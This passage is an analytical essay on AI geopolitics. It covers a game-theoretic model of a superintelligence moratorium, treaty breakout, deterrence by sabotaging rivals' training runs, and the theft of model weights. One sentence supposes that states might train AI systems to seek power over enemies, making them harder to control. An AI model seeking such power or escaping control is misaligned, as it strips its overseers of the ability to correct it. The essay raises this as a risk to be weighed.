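Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when two self-interested states would both choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes every precaution. Their choices depend on four quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
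- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of catastrophe, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology.

Their values determine which of four strategic worlds the states are in. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

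Let s be the safety of racing (0.85), P the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ the advantage from cutting corners. A joint pause is stable if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1,

and a joint race is stable as long as

C < sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues leave out theft, which would narrow the gap and probably reduce the winner's advantage. The table applies their formulas with σ = 0.1 to a leader with a 73% chance of winning, and then to the same leader after a theft.

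| Situation | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | A joint race is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Leader ahead, winner takes everything | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Theft closes the gap | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Theft closes the gap and lowers W to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Theft makes a joint pause possible in more cases, because a laggard that has caught up gains less by neglecting safety. But it also makes a joint race stable in more cases, because the leader is now more likely to lose if it is careful while its rival races. If both governments think catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good, a pause is the only stable outcome before the theft. Afterwards, a pause and a race are both stable, so a pause depends on the governments trusting each other.

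The pause in this game resembles a slow, careful race more than a ban, because someone still wins, only with full precautions. The game also happens in a single move, so it cannot represent a state that signs an agreement and then cheats.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes open letters, opinion polls and the British summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks. President Trump, who has dismissed the safety warnings, would put C much lower. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung is also a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for his earlier one.

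### Breaking out of a treaty

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner objects that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. A government that takes AI seriously enough to sign would also realise that being a few months behind could mean staying behind for good, so it would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would fear that its rival was already running one.

Aschenbrenner thinks a pause in AI resembles a treaty that leaves both superpowers with no nuclear warheads. Such a treaty would be unstable, because the first side to build a few bombs would have a huge advantage. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more could not threaten to overwhelm the other. He also notes that climate treaties have gone badly, even though climate seems a much easier problem.

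The danger of a breakout depends on how long it stays hidden and how far behind the cheating country starts. Suppose both countries stop while America is 6.5 months ahead, and China secretly resumes at its old pace. China would need 6.5 months to reach the models America already has, so America would have that long to detect the cheating and restart while still ahead.

If China copies the American models during the pause and can build on them, it starts level with the United States and gains a month's lead for every month that passes before anyone notices. A leader that pauses with poor security may therefore lose its lead before it learns that anyone has broken the agreement.

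American cheating on an agreement would hurt China more than the reverse, because China starts behind. Every month of secret American work would widen the gap. China would therefore want faster detection than America needs, unless it trusted its spies to steal whatever America built. If America secured its laboratories against theft, China would lose that reassurance, and America would probably have to offer more inspection in return.

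Katzke and Futerman's argument that imperfect checks are enough also answers the breakout objection. They would have governments watch for large data centres and rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They don't think a treaty would need much enforcement, since the prospect of war might deter cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, by contrast, say that enforcement would have to be very strong, and that few concrete proposals exist beyond severe economic sanctions.

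Katzke and Futerman base some of their optimism on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it has spread through the army and the economy. For AI in general, the uses are hard to tell apart and the spread is deep. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would look different from civilian work and would not yet be part of anyone's economy.

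Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets. Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military AI to carry visible marks, such as watermarks or separate hardware. This could reduce suspicion about weapons, but it would not limit how capable anyone's models become.

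Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count even without theft. Stolen copies make verification harder. Inspectors who look for large training runs would miss a state that had stolen a trained model, because that state would not need to do the run. They could count its chips, but they could not easily tell whether the chips were running a stolen model or an ordinary one. So an agreement that limits training would also have to keep existing models from spreading.

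After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The incident channel might prevent a false alarm from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit anyone's AI development, so it does not address the breakout problem.

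### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another without a treaty, through mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, no state would try to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to derail the project. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and fire missiles at data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such threats cost a state much less than a race and are less likely to fail.

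Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage requires a good deal of access to the other side. A state has to find its rival's most advanced project, judge how close it is to success, and be able to damage it without starting a war. That access would often make theft possible too, since an agent who can corrupt a training run may also be able to copy the trained model.

Hardened security threatens the deterrence arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, only missiles remain as a threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. They add that even states at war have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, so covert means may be weaker than the proposal needs.

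A country could, however, be well protected against theft and still open to sabotage, because weights are easier to guard than training data. This combination would suit MAIM well, which relies on the threat of sabotage. But any laboratory in this position would keep trying to secure its training data.

Theft by a third party would undermine MAIM more directly, because its deterrence depends on the threat of sabotaging a project in a known place. Once another government or a criminal group has a copy of the weights, wrecking the original data centre does not remove the model, and nobody may know where the copy is.

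Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that deterrence could last. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a state build dangerous systems without a large data centre, so threats against data centres would only delay progress. Every important government would also have to believe the threat, and one that did not understand it might blunder into an attack. States preparing to sabotage each other might also train AI systems to seek power over an enemy, which could make those systems harder to control.

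Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research, and they suspect that politicians would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That makes the threat of attack less credible while there is still time to carry it out. They think a government might risk war if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as America risked nuclear war over Cuba, but by then an attack might come too late.

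Karl Mueller, in the collection on the AGI race, notes that the victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish, which weakens any threat of retaliation. This helps MAIM, because a state can sabotage its rival at less risk to itself. But the same secrecy would let a state sabotage a competitor's ordinary commercial AI, and the competitor might respond by attacking the wrong country.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because a race also raises the risk of war and they cannot say which of the two would raise it more.

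### Whether speed could bring stability

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one. She argues that states miscalculate because they are unsure what their rivals can do and where they would draw the line. America and the Soviet Union understood each other's nuclear forces poorly between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A long period in which everyone expects AGI and nobody knows who is close to it could be similar. She would rather shorten that period, provided governments can watch each other's progress.

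She also expects AGI itself to help. A system that simulated a crisis could show leaders how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side, and governments using similar systems might come to share expectations.

Kreps asks for only limited openness, in which states and companies would watch test results, published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use. She concedes that code is easy to copy or conceal, and that a state that revealed its progress while its rival hid its own would be at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, much longer than AI companies now expect, so the uncertain period she wants to shorten may already be short.

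Miles Brundage argues the opposite in the same collection. He thinks fast competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and he cites the drop in the time they allow for outside testing, from months in some earlier cases to days or weeks. He also says the leading companies are far from able to keep out sophisticated state attackers. If he is right, the speed Kreps recommends would make theft easier, and theft would undermine the indicators she relies on. A state running a stolen model would have no large training run or test results for its rivals to observe, so they would underestimate it.

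Kreps welcomes the Trump administration's support for models with published weights, because outsiders can check them. Publishing the weights would end theft, but it would also give up the lead and let terrorists have the models. Her argument is a better reason for showing rivals what a model can do than for moving faster.

### Whether the alternatives need less security

A pause, deterrence and Kreps's open race all work badly if spies can copy models freely. If these alternatives needed as much security as racing does, that would support the claim that only hardened racing is viable.

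The main advantage of a pause is time to improve security. A two-year pause starting in January 2027 would last through 2028, which the SL5 Task Force thinks is the earliest year the strongest protection could be possible. Nobody would build the next generation of models in the meantime. Companies could also withdraw their most dangerous models from customers and store them securely.

A theft during a pause would also do less harm, because the thief would get a model that the leader had judged not yet too dangerous to build. In a race, the thief might get the system that determines which state dominates the others. A state that had signed an agreement might have less reason to steal, though it would still want insurance in case the other side cheated.

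The need for security lasts longer under a pause, however. Because the frontier doesn't advance, a copy stolen in the first year is just as useful in the fifth. If the chance of theft were 10% a year, the chance of at least one theft during a five-year pause would be 41%. The laboratories would also have to admit inspectors.

A pause of a year or two is probably the better choice if it begins before AI can do most AI research and companies use the time to harden their security. Once a rival has copied an automated researcher, a pause needs almost as much security as a race, because the rival could use the copy to break out of the pause.

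Deterrence requires laboratories to keep their weights from spreading while remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Nobody has shown how a government could maintain that balance, which may be harder than either racing or pausing, even if deterrence needs less security overall.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection on the AGI race, argues that AI will not let anyone safely disarm a nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys and keep its systems off networks, and because no attacker can rehearse such a strike realistically. If he is right, all these demands may be lower than they seem, because a lead of a few months would not be decisive and breaking out of an agreement would be less tempting. Racing would also be less urgent. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is strongest if superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent, but in that case a single theft during a hardened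 race would also do the most damage.

Aschenbrenner wants a deal with China once America is clearly winning, so his dispute with supporters of a treaty is partly about whether to negotiate before or after the race. America would negotiate from a stronger position afterwards, but the deal would still need inspectors who could find hidden projects, and laboratories would still need to keep their models from being copied. The models would also be far more dangerous by then.
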